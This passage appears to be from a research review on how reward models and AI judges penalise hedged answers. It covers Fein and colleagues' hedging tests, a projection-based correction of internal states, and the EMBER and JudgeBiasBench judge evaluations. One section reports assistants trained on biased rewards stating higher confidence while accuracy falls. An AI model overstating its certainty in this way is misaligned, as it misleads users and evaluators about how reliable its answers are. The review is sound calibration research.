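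Suppose an assistant writes a fluent paragraph about Mauritania that wrongly names Nouadhibou as the capital, and the reward model rates it 1, against an average of 0.5. Under PPO-C, the assistant receives a reward of 1.4 if it states a confidence of 0.9 and 0.7 if it states 0.2. A clumsy paragraph that correctly names Nouakchott might be rated 0, and PPO-C would then reward the assistant for stating low confidence.

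In experiments by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers missed most factual errors, especially in assertive texts. If similar raters choose the answers in the preference data, PPO-M will teach the reward model to favour high confidence on answers whose errors the raters missed. PPO-M removes the reward model's general preference for high confidence scores, but it can't remove biases that affected which answers the raters chose.

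Another problem is that PPO-C averages ratings across different prompts, but a reward model's scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt. If a reward model tends to rate cooking answers higher than legal ones, PPO-C would reward high confidence in mediocre recipes and low confidence in good legal answers.

Substantial overconfidence can remain after PPO-C training. When Llama 3 had to answer GSM8K problems with only a number and no reasoning, it was right about 10% of the time but still stated an average confidence of roughly 90%. After standard PPO, its average stated confidence was about 99%.

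Leng and colleagues also measured only the scores, so their experiments do not show whether an assistant that learns to write "Confidence: 6" would hedge more in replies where nobody asks for a number.

### Other causes of overconfidence

Correcting the reward model may not be enough, because several papers from 2026 point to other causes of overconfidence. Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also produced extremely overconfident models. These rewards depend on whether an answer passes a check, so a reward model's bias toward confidence can't explain the result. Supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration but smaller gains in performance. The researchers measured the probabilities that models assigned to their decisions, which may behave differently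 from stated scores.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) offers an explanation for this overconfidence. PPO and similar algorithms maximise reward, so they shift probability towards the answers with the highest reward, even if there was good reason to be uncertain between them. A model that began by giving one answer 60% of the time may end up giving it almost every time without learning anything new about the question.

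Overconfidence may also come from how models assess their own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites the reward-model bias, but argues that instruction-tuned models are overconfident specifically when they judge answers they wrote themselves. It proposes a way to reduce this overconfidence at inference time, without retraining. Both explanations could be true, since a biased reward model might add to an existing tendency.

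The starting model may also limit what a better reward can achieve. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models that reason at length tend to state confidence within a narrow range, and that this continues throughout training even when the reward penalises miscalibration. If a model almost never states 3 out of 10, training has few chances to reward that score. Fine-tuning the models before this training to spread out their scores improved calibration for all five training methods the paper tested, without reducing accuracy.

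PPO-M and PPO-C would face the same difficulty, because they can reward only the scores that an assistant states. Leng and colleagues examined the probabilities of different confidence scores on TruthfulQA and found that the model trained with standard PPO favoured 10, while the one trained with PPO-M favoured 9. Llama 3 answered fewer than half of those questions correctly after either kind of training.

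## Recent reward models still mark down hedged answers

Fein and colleagues tested newer reward models on matched pairs of complete answers, with pairs for both right and wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues had scored unfinished openings, and Leng and colleagues had changed confidence scores, but neither method can show how a reward model treats an ordinary hedged sentence.

The study covers five public reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which share a training procedure but start from different language models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. At the time, the Skywork Llama model led the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench. The Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) made the fourth model, also from Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth is OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model from 2023, included as an older comparison. The results may not hold for the private reward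 models behind commercial assistants.

The questions came from four sets: MMLU (13,542 test questions), a multiple-choice version of GSM8K (7,468), 18 tasks from the BigBench collection of varied reasoning problems (5,567), and PlausibleQA (738). PlausibleQA ranks wrong answers by how believable they are, and the researchers used the three most believable for each question. They wrote every answer both as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X".

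None of the answers contains a strengthener, so the test measures the penalty for hedging separately from any bonus for emphasis. The researchers judged the results against the ordering described earlier, which ranks a plain right answer first, then a hedged right one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one.

### The size of the penalty

When an answer is wrong, a reward model should prefer the hedged version. On average across the four question sets, DeBERTa did so 34% of the time, the AllenAI model 26%, Skywork Qwen 8B 13%, and the other two Skywork models 5% each. On GSM8K, Skywork Llama preferred the hedged wrong answer in fewer than 1 in 100 pairs. Of the 20 combinations of model and question set, only the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA preferred the hedged version more than half the time (63%).

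Hedging a right answer also made the reward models less likely to prefer it to a wrong one:

| Reward model | Picks the right answer, plain | Picks the right answer, hedged | Penalty in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 59% | 28% | 30.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 76% | 53% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 75% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 73% | 46% | 27.1 |

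The penalties are from the paper's appendix. The second column is an average that weights the four question sets equally, and the first column is the second plus the penalty. The average drop was 22.6 percentage points, which Fein and colleagues write as 22.6%. Average accuracy fell from about 66% to 44%, so the models made about a third fewer correct choices with the hedge.

Three of the five models did worse than chance when choosing between a hedged right answer and a plain wrong one. Preferring the wrong answer here is an error whether a scorer should ignore hedges or follow the ordering. DeBERTa's small penalty offers little reassurance, because the model was already at chance on plain answers and had little accuracy to lose.

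The four newer reward models preferred plain right answers to hedged ones, and this preference depended only slightly on whether they ranked the right answer first. Marking down a hedge might be reasonable if a model were confident that the answer was right, so the researchers separated questions on which a model ranked the plain right answer first from those on which it ranked a wrong answer higher. The models preferred the plain version of the right answer to the hedged one 95% to 99% of the time in the first group and 74% to 94% of the time in the second.

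Some of the penalty could be for length, since the hedge adds seven words to a very short answer. Fein and colleagues didn't test a neutral seven-word opening, which would have settled the question. In a separate test, they had a language model rewrite correct GSM8K solutions at nearly three times the length. This lowered the newer models' accuracy by 8 to 25 points but raised DeBERTa's from 50% to 84%, and DeBERTa also penalized hedges least. However, among the four newer models, the AllenAI model had the largest penalty for length and the smallest for hedging, so length probably doesn't explain everything.

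### Subtracting the hedge

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias without retraining the reward models. Before a reward model gives a score, it turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, its internal state. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, write the usual last step as

r = w · h + b

Here h is the internal state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results.

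If hedging changes the internal state in a consistent way, we can measure that change and take it out:

1. Run many hedged answers and their plain versions through the reward model and record the internal states.
2. Average the hedged states, average the plain states, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the direction in which a hedge typically moves the state.
3. For any new answer, work out how far its state lies along that direction, and subtract that amount.
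4. Compute the reward from what remains.

An invented example with only two numbers per state shows the arithmetic. Suppose the reward is 5 minus the second number. Four answers have these states:

| Answer | State | Reward | Distance along the hedge direction | State after subtraction | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, plain | (4, −3) | 8 | 0 | (4, −3) | 8 |
| Right, hedged | (7, 1) | 4 | 5 | (4, −3) | 8 |
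| Wrong, hedged | (3, 4) | 1 | 5 | (0, 0) | 5 |
| Wrong, plain | (0, 0) | 5 | 0 | (0, 0) | 5 |

The hedged states average (5, 2.5) and the plain ones (2, −1.5), so they differ by (3, 4). This difference has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, p = (0.6, 0.8). The hedged right answer has state (7, 1), which lies 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5 units along p. Subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) leaves (4, −3), the same state as the plain right answer. Before this correction, the plain wrong answer outscored the hedged right one by 5 to 4, but afterwards right answers score higher than wrong ones whatever the wording.

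In general,

new state = h − α × (p · h) × p

α sets the strength of the correction, which removes everything along the direction when α is 1 and half of it when α is 0.5. The correction overshoots when α is above 1. At 1.5, the hedged right answer in the example would score 10 and the hedged wrong one 7, each 2 points higher than its plain version.

For the hedging test, Fein and colleagues set α to 1. They built the direction from questions outside the test set, using 500 for each of three datasets and 1,172 for BigBench.

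### What the correction changed

The next table shows how often each model made each of three choices before and after the correction, with each question set again weighted equally. The last column includes only questions on which the model ranked the plain right answer above a wrong one.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong over plain wrong | Hedged right over wrong | Plain right over hedged right |
|---|---|---|---|
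| DeBERTa | 34% → 46% | 40% → 49% | 70% → 59% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 5% → 60% | 28% → 60% | 99% → 63% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 13% → 64% | 53% → 74% | 97% → 68% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 26% → 70% | 52% → 75% | 95% → 72% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 5% → 60% | 46% → 72% | 98% → 65% |

For the four newer models, the correction almost eliminated the penalty for hedging a right answer, leaving it between −1.5 and 1.8 points. Their scoring of wrong answers also improved a great deal. But the results in the last column got worse by the researchers' own ordering, which places a plain right answer above a hedged one. The newer models almost always followed that ordering before the correction, but only about two thirds of the time afterwards. Overall, the correction moved the models towards scoring hedged and plain answers alike, though they still somewhat favoured plain right answers and hedged wrong ones.

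Fein and colleagues point out that this remaining preference depends on whether the model ranked the answers correctly. After the correction, when a model had ranked them wrongly, it preferred the plain version of the right answer only 33% to 48% of the time on average. There were exceptions, such as Skywork Qwen 8B on GSM8K, at 61%.

In the invented example, the correction left no preference because the hedge moved right and wrong answers by the same amount. If the hedge instead moved right answers by (3, 5) and wrong answers by (3, 3), the average would still be (3, 4), so the correction would be the same. After the correction, a hedge would then lower a right answer's score by 0.36 points and raise a wrong answer's score by 0.36 points, as the ordering requires. Something similar may happen in the real models, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

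The researchers checked whether removing a single direction from the models' internal states was enough. Before the removal, a simple classifier could use those states to tell hedged from plain answers, with an AUC between 0.81 and 1.00 depending on the model. Afterwards, a new classifier's AUC was only 0.52 to 0.56, close to chance. The same method worked poorly for sycophancy, a reward model's tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

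The correction did little harm to the models' general ability to pick the better answer. Fein and colleagues report an average accuracy on RewardBench 2 of 70.1% both before and after, although the per-model figures in their appendix average 70.2% before and 69.8% after. DeBERTa lost 2.2 points, and no other model changed by more than 0.6. The researchers designed their statistical test to rule out only a loss of 5 points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, but the measured changes were much smaller.

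Results on RewardBench 2 suggest that the correction also works on wording other than the template phrase "I'm not entirely sure". The correction changed which answer a reward model preferred in 257 pairs. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each answer expressed, from 1 to 10, without knowing which one the correction favoured. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40, so neither group sounded very uncertain.

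### When the correction removes too much

Fein and colleagues also adapted Leng and colleagues' test to use words instead of numbers, because they had found that some reward models favour particular numbers. They added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to each right answer and noted which label earned the highest reward. A good reward model should favour "high" on questions it gets right and lower labels on questions it gets wrong. They measured how closely each model followed this pattern with a Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders and runs from −1 to 1.

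They then built a direction for each label and subtracted all three at different strengths:

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

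At full strength, the correction doubled the correlation for Skywork Qwen 8B but more than halved it for the two models based on Llama, which started with the highest correlations. Fein and colleagues say a suitable α significantly improves every model, but Skywork Llama's gain of 0.003 is well within its margin of error of 0.009, and DeBERTa's correlation stayed close to zero.

The losses probably occur because the subtracted directions also carry information about whether the answer is right. In the two-number example, suppose the plain right answer had the state (1, −7) instead of (4, −3). It would earn 12, 7 points more than the plain wrong answer. Its state would also have a component of −5 along the hedge direction, pointing away from hedging. The correction would remove that component, changing the state to (4, −3) and the reward to 8, so the lead would shrink from 7 points to 3.

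Fein and colleagues expected something like this. If a reward model favours "high" whatever the answer, the direction mostly contains that bias, and removing it reveals the model's information about correctness. If the labels already reflect that information, removing the direction discards some of it. The results fit this account, but the researchers didn't measure how much information about correctness each direction held.

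The collapse at 1.5 probably has more to do with overshooting. If the correction reverses a preference so strongly that one label wins on nearly every answer, the choice of label can't vary with correctness, so the correlation drops to about zero.

A developer would therefore need to tune α for each reward model, using questions with known answers. Choosing the best α from the table makes the method look slightly better than it would perform on new questions, because the researchers tested every value of α on the same data.

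### Other recent tests of certainty

Liu and colleagues tested a similar correction on five other reward models, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters. They changed the weights w instead of each answer's internal state, which is equivalent for a reward of the form w · h + b. In the two-number example, the weights are (0, −1), and subtracting their component along the hedge direction gives (0.48, −0.36). Applying these new weights to the original states gives the same corrected rewards of 8 and 5.

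They treat liking for confident language and reaction to hedging as separate attributes, two of seven that also include length and formatting. For each attribute, they choose the correction strength that changes the rewards most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preference pairs within a set limit. Separate strengths worked better than a shared one, which agrees with Fein and colleagues' experience with α. On a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by their influence on the rewards and corrects up to four.

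One of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks, JudgeBiasBench, tests seven biases, including one towards assertive answers. The correction raised average accuracy on it from 67.0% to 73.9%. They do not give separate results for assertiveness, so the improvement is only weak evidence of a bias towards confident wording. They also trained two assistants with a corrected reward model and reported less padding and sycophancy, but did not measure hedging.

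*HARVE* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs in which the worse answer has one targeted flaw but keeps the length, structure and register of the better one. One of its five categories covers answers that agree too much with the user or leave out appropriate caveats. These pairs are closer to real advice than a multiple-choice question with a hedge in front, and matching their length avoids the problem of the seven extra words. But a reward model could fail in this category because it rewards flattery, so results for the whole category can't show how it scores caveats.

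*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset favoured vague statements more than people did. This is consistent with reward models marking down hedged answers, because an answer can be vague without expressing doubt. "The capital of Mauritania is a major city near the coast" contains no hedge but tells the reader less than "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". Together with Fein and colleagues' results, this suggests that reward models may penalise admitting doubt more than failing to commit to an answer.

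*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models express uncertainty, also describes reward models as biased towards certainty, but it relies on earlier studies without a new test. The evidence on recent models therefore comes mainly from Fein and colleagues, who used one hedge and questions with short, checkable answers. None of these studies tested whether the penalty is as large for a hedge in the middle of a long answer, or for one that explains what the assistant is unsure about.

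### Whether the bias reaches the assistant

Fein and colleagues did not train an assistant with rewards corrected for hedging. They did use a corrected reward model to pick the best of 64 sampled answers, but that model was corrected only for length. The later *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons not to assume that a correction that works on a benchmark will also work in training.

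Their argument is that removing one bias can make training exploit another. In their simplest mathematical example, a reward model gives a point for each unit of length, of confidence and of real quality. Removing the reward for length changes the trained assistant's average confidence by

−(covariance of length and confidence) / β

The covariance measures how length and confidence vary together in the starting assistant's answers, and β is the penalty for drifting from that assistant. If its longer answers tend to sound less sure, the covariance is negative and correcting for length makes the assistant sound more confident. A benchmark with a fixed set of answers can't measure this effect, because the covariance depends on which assistant the developer trains. Correcting for hedging could have a similar side effect, such as making answers longer.

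The researchers saw this kind of shift when they trained Llama 3.2 3B with rewards from Skywork Llama 8B, one of the models in the hedging test, minus a penalty for each token. With the strongest penalty, answers shortened from 204 tokens to 170. Average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right, with AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so that test alone would not have shown the decline. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models favour the more confident answers that result.

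They recommend trying a corrected reward model on at least two different assistants, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as accuracy. They also recommend reporting the size of the rewards, which matters because the hedging correction can shrink the differences between them. On RewardBench 2, it reduced the average gap between chosen and rejected answers from 10.7 to 7.6 for Skywork Qwen 8B, and from 20.2 to 5.2 for another Skywork model. Smaller gaps have roughly the same effect as a larger β, so a developer who left the other settings alone would train the assistant less strongly. Benchmark accuracy would not show this, because it depends only on which answer scores higher.

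A strong bias in a reward model does not always make the assistant state higher confidence. Skywork Llama 8B scored plain wrong answers above hedged ones about 95% of the time, yet 600 steps of training on its rewards without a length penalty left the assistant's stated confidence where it had started. The researchers measured stated confidence, not hedges, and longer training or a smaller β might have had a different effect.

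## AI judges and hedged answers

Developers can give an AI judge written instructions about what to ignore, which they can't do with a reward model. For example, they can tell it to consider only whether an answer is correct. They can also put the right answer in its prompt. With both, how sure an answer sounds should have little effect on the judge's rating.

Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, used a benchmark called EMBER to test whether such expressions affect AI judges' ratings. The judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3, which newer models have since overtaken. The design is still useful because it includes a plain, a strengthened and a hedged version of every answer, so it can show separately whether emphasis raises ratings and whether hedging lowers them.

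### How EMBER works

The first part has 2,000 answers to factual questions, half from GPT-4 and half from Bing's chatbot. People had already marked each answer right or wrong. The judge sees the question, a reference answer and the answer to grade, and replies only "Yes" or "No". The second part has 823 instructions, each with a correct and an incorrect response. The judge must pick the correct one without a reference. Lee and colleagues showed it every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because judges sometimes favour whichever response comes first.

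The researchers took the 20 most common strengtheners and the 20 most common weakeners from lists that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues compiled from chatbot answers. They sampled these phrases in proportion to their frequency and had GPT-4o insert them without changing the claim. They checked the results by hand and edited about 2% of the answers in the first part and 4% in the second.

Besides accuracy, they measured how often a marker changed the judge's verdict on the same answer:

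verdict switch rate = share that changed from correct to incorrect + share that changed from incorrect to correct

A judge's verdict switch rate can be much larger than its change in accuracy, because switches from correct to incorrect offset switches from incorrect to correct. When both responses in a pair contained a hedge, Llama 3 8B switched 22.1% of its verdicts, 10.1% from correct to incorrect and 12.0% from incorrect to correct, so its accuracy rose by only 1.9 points. A high switch rate therefore shows that the rewording changed many verdicts, but not which wording the judge favors.

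### Grading against a reference answer

These are the shares of GPT-4's 844 right answers that each judge accepted:

| Judge | Plain | Strengthened | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Every judge accepted plain answers most often and hedged answers least often. Lee and colleagues seem to be mistaken in describing GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that favoured answers with markers, because their main table swaps its results for right and wrong answers. The figures above come from their separate results for the two sets of questions, where hedging lowered GPT-4 Turbo's acceptance of right answers from 84.5% to 81.0% on one set and from 98.0% to 95.1% on the other.

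The penalty varied much more in size than in direction. Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges are less sensitive to markers, but GPT-4o lost 19 points while GPT-4 Turbo lost about 3. The penalty also depended on the answers being judged. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct answers from Bing's chatbot fell by only 6.6 points, from 88.9% to 82.3%.

The judges rejected more wrong answers when the answers were hedged. GPT-4o correctly rejected 82.1% of GPT-4's plain wrong answers and 88.6% of the hedged ones, while Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 46.8% to 87.2%. This is mostly because the judges were more likely to reject hedged answers in general, including correct ones.

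An AI judge's bias against hedged answers matters when developers use the judge to measure a model's accuracy. GPT-4 answered 844 of 1,000 questions correctly. If it worded its answers plainly, GPT-4o as the judge would accept 92.7% of the right answers and 17.9% of the 156 wrong ones, giving GPT-4 a score of 81%. If GPT-4 hedged every answer, its score would be 64%. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, hedging would lower the score from 88% to 42%. A developer could easily mistake either drop for a loss of knowledge.

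### Choosing between two answers

In the second part, the judge had to find the correct response without help. The table shows how often each judge did so:

| Judge | Both plain | Right strengthened, wrong plain | Right hedged, wrong strengthened | Right hedged, wrong plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 67.4% | 52.2% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 83.3% | 75.8% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 70.4% | 63.4% | 58.0% |
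| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 89.8% | 88.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 90.9% | 90.3% | 88.3% |

The last column is the clearest evidence of error, since choosing an unhedged wrong answer over a hedged right one fails both standards for an unbiased scorer. GPT-4o's 5-point drop is modest, while Llama 3 8B did slightly worse than chance.

All five judges picked a hedged right answer more often when the wrong answer was emphatic than when it was plain. They evidently penalized emphasis as well as hedging, though less heavily. The OpenAssistant reward model also ranked plain answers highest, then emphatic ones, then hedged ones. Some of the penalty on emphasis may be for clumsy English. One emphatic answer in EMBER reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", which a careful reader might mark down for its style alone.

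Lee and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's responses with GPT-3.5 Turbo's, using Llama 3 70B as the judge. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons when neither model hedged. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, it won 22.8%.

This 36-point drop is more than twice the 16.5 points that the same judge lost on pairs with one right and one wrong response. In the new comparison, both responses could be right, and a judge choosing between two right answers may reasonably prefer the unhedged one, so some of the drop may reflect good judgement.

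The test also hedged all of GPT-4o's responses, whereas an honest assistant would hedge only some. If it hedged a fifth of them at random, its win rate would be 0.8 × 58.6 + 0.2 × 22.8, or about 51%. Hedging roughly a quarter would eliminate its lead over a much weaker model. The win rate would fall less if the hedged responses were mainly ones that would have lost anyway.

### Hedges that sound like refusals

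A few of EMBER's hedges arguably do more than express doubt. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" makes up 10.3% of the hedges and "I don't know" another 4.4%. A judge could reasonably read either as declining to answer, even if the correct answer follows. Another 6.7% are "Seems unlikely", which is hard to add to a statement without partly contradicting it.

These phrases could lower the acceptance rate considerably. If GPT-4o rejected every right answer with one of the first two phrases and treated all other hedges as plain text, it would accept about 79% of GPT-4's hedged right answers. If it also rejected every right answer with "Seems unlikely", it would accept 73%, close to the 73.7% that Lee and colleagues found.

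However, the other judges graded answers with the same mix of hedges. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B each lost only about 3 points, so they must have accepted most of the right answers with these phrases. GPT-4o lost much less on the answers from Bing's chatbot. Llama 3 8B's acceptance fell by half, far more than three phrases could explain. The objection is plausible for GPT-4o's 19-point drop but doesn't explain the general pattern. Results for each phrase would settle this, but Lee and colleagues don't report them.

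### People with the same reference answers

To compare the AI judges with people, Lee and colleagues took 100 items from the first part and recruited nine proficient English speakers through a university's online community. Three people graded the plain versions, three the strengthened and three the hedged, and all of them could see the reference answers.

| Version | Accuracy | Agreement (1 is perfect) |
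|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.3% | 0.79 |
| Strengthened | 87.3% | 0.74 |
| Hedged | 87.0% | 0.68 |

Rating an answer against a reference is mostly a matter of checking whether the two match. Participants were instructed to compare the answer with the reference and not to search for anything. If the reference is "Watson" and "Crick" and the answer names both, the writer's confidence makes no difference. Free feedback had a similar effect on persuasion in the weight-guessing experiments.

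Lee and colleagues' conclusion that human judges show no bias against markers is too broad, because the study didn't test raters without references, such as the crowdworkers who reported fewer errors in assertive texts. The human judges' lack of bias does make the AI judges' results more striking, since the AI judges had the reference too.

The sample is also very small. Each accuracy figure covers 300 judgments, so the difference between 87.3% and 87.0% is a single judgment. Even if the judgments were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points either way, and with only three people in each group, the real uncertainty is probably larger. Across GPT-4's right and wrong answers combined, hedging lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 15 points, GPT-4 Turbo's by about 2 and Llama 3 70B's by about 1. The study gives some evidence that people with references do better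 than GPT-4o, but it is too small to show that they do better than the other two.

Overall accuracy may also hide part of an effect. If people rejected an extra 5 in every 100 hedged answers, whether right or wrong, they would make more mistakes on right answers and fewer on wrong ones. Their accuracy would fall by only about 3.5 points, which this study could easily miss. Agreement was lowest for the hedged answers. People may have differed over whether a hedged answer counts, but with three people in a group, the low agreement might also be chance.

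### Newer judges and emphatic errors

More recent tests include much stronger judges. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents JudgeBiasBench, which Liu and colleagues used to test their corrected reward models. The benchmark covers 12 biases, including a bias towards assertiveness. For that bias, it has 351 pairs of responses that people had ranked. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote each pair to make the worse response sound more certain and the better one less certain. A stronger Gemini model then checked that the better response was still better.

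They report the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting:

| Judge | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.3% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 26.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% |
| Selene 1 Mini | 43.8% |
| Auto-J 13B | 45.5% |
| Prometheus 7B V2 | 68.4% |

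The large general-purpose models from 2025 did far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Three of the four smaller models fine-tuned for judging (JudgeLM, Selene, Auto-J and Prometheus) did worst of all. Zhou, Huang and colleagues suggest that this kind of training can teach a judge to rely on superficial cues.

Unlike the verdict switch rate, this measure leaves out verdicts that changed from wrong to correct, so it can make an inconsistent judge look biased. Over all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from correct to wrong but also 291 from wrong to correct. Its accuracy therefore fell by only about 2 points, although 10.2% of its correct verdicts became wrong. Prometheus's changes were much more lopsided, with 1,251 from correct to wrong and 352 from wrong to correct. There are no such counts for assertiveness alone, but Claude's 5.9% is about 18 verdicts, and some of those could have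 changed because of ordinary inconsistency.

JudgeBiasBench may also measure the effect of emphasis more than that of hedging. Its example of assertiveness pairs a plain statement, "0.9 is greater than 0.11", with a wrong answer that begins with "Undoubtedly". The rewriting was meant to weaken or remove assertiveness in the better response, so many of those responses may contain no hedge.

This might explain an apparent conflict over the Skywork Llama reward model, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested alongside the judges. In their test, only 6.3% of its correct verdicts became wrong, but in Fein and colleagues' experiment, hedging the right answer lowered its accuracy by 27 points. Both results would follow if emphasis has little effect on the model's scores and hedging lowers them sharply. The two tests also used very different texts, so this is only one possible explanation.

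In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 500 pairs of answers from TruthfulQA, giving the wrong answers assertive wording and the right answers hedged wording. Without any special warning, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%.

These scores are encouraging, but Yin and colleagues give no accuracy for the original pairs, so it is unclear how many errors the wording caused. The hedging may also be weaker than they intended. In their printed example, the "hedged" answer states, without expressing doubt, that nothing in particular happens to your hair and fingernails after you die. TruthfulQA has also been public for years, so a judge may already be able to answer its questions and have no need to rely on tone. It might do worse on questions it couldn't answer itself.

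The same judges did much worse in a companion test on authority, where the wrong answers cited invented studies or institutions. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 only 51.0%, about the same as guessing. At least one right answer was hedged too. It said there was no link between the MMR vaccine and autism but ended "not totally sure though", and it lost to an answer citing Andrew Wakefield's retracted 1998 paper. The citations are probably the main reason for the lower scores. If so, a wrong answer that seems to have a source is much more likely to mislead a strong judge than one that is presented as "an indisputable fact".

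### Telling the judge about an answer's tone

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had AI judges compare pairs of computer programs, repairs or software tests, one good and one bad. They added a note to the judge's instructions describing the first response as having "a confident, constructive tone" and the second as having "a hesitant, somewhat negative tone". They didn't change the code, so the note gave no information about whether it worked.

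The good response was sometimes first and sometimes second, which makes it possible to see how often the note attracted the judge to good and bad code. These are the shares of code-generation comparisons in which each judge picked the response that the note called confident:

| Judge | When it was good, without and with the note | When it was bad, without and with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 67.5% → 76.4% | 24.6% → 33.2% |
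| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 61.0% → 92.6% | 55.7% → 91.6% |

The note made Qwen3 4B about 9 percentage points more likely to pick the first response, whether that response was good or bad. The code had almost no effect on Qwen2.5 Coder's choices after the note was added. It picked the "confident" response more than 9 times in 10, whether that response was good or bad.

This is strong evidence that a description of tone can sway small judges, but it does not directly test hedging. The note combined confidence with a positive attitude, and the judge may have treated it as a hint from whoever wrote the instructions. A general-purpose Qwen judge gave a usable verdict on only about 44% of inputs, so the figures for Qwen3 4B may leave out many comparisons.

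Zhao and colleagues report a similar effect for a GPT judge, but those figures need an explanation before anyone relies on them. In each of the three tasks, all 12 of GPT's overall scores exceed the corresponding Qwen3 4B scores by a constant: 12.48 points for code generation, 8.50 for repair and 19.03 for tests. Separate measurements of two models would not match like this. The most likely cause is an error in preparing the table, which is also a reason for some caution about the paper's other results.

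### Warnings and second looks

The easiest remedy, short of rewriting answers before the judge sees them, is to change the judge's instructions. Lee and colleagues tried two changes with Llama 3 70B. One added the sentence "The epistemic markers in the output may be deceiving," and the other told the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict.

| Instructions | Right GPT-4 answers accepted, plain → hedged | Right response picked, both plain → right one hedged |
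|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% → 91.8% | 88.5% → 72.0% |
| With the warning | 93.6% → 89.3% | 88.3% → 74.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 93.6% → 80.0% | 94.8% → 87.1% |

They say both changes made the judge more robust, but this holds only for the pairs, where reasoning cut the drop from 16.5 points to 7.7. When the judge graded right answers against a reference, the warning increased the drop from 3.0 points to 4.3, and reasoning increased it to 13.6. Writing out its reasoning may lead a judge to count a hedge as a flaw. The warning was also ambiguous, because a judge told that markers may be deceiving could treat an answer that contains one as less reliable.

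Yin and colleagues wrote a clearer warning, in which they described confidence bias, told the judge not to penalise phrases such as "I'm not sure", and asked it to consider only the facts. They also tested self-correction, in which the judge gives a verdict, examines whether bias influenced it, and then decides again with that analysis in the prompt. For comparison, they had a smaller model, trained to detect four other biases, examine the verdict instead.

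| Judge | Standard | Warning | Self-correction | Outside critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 91.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% | 91.6% |

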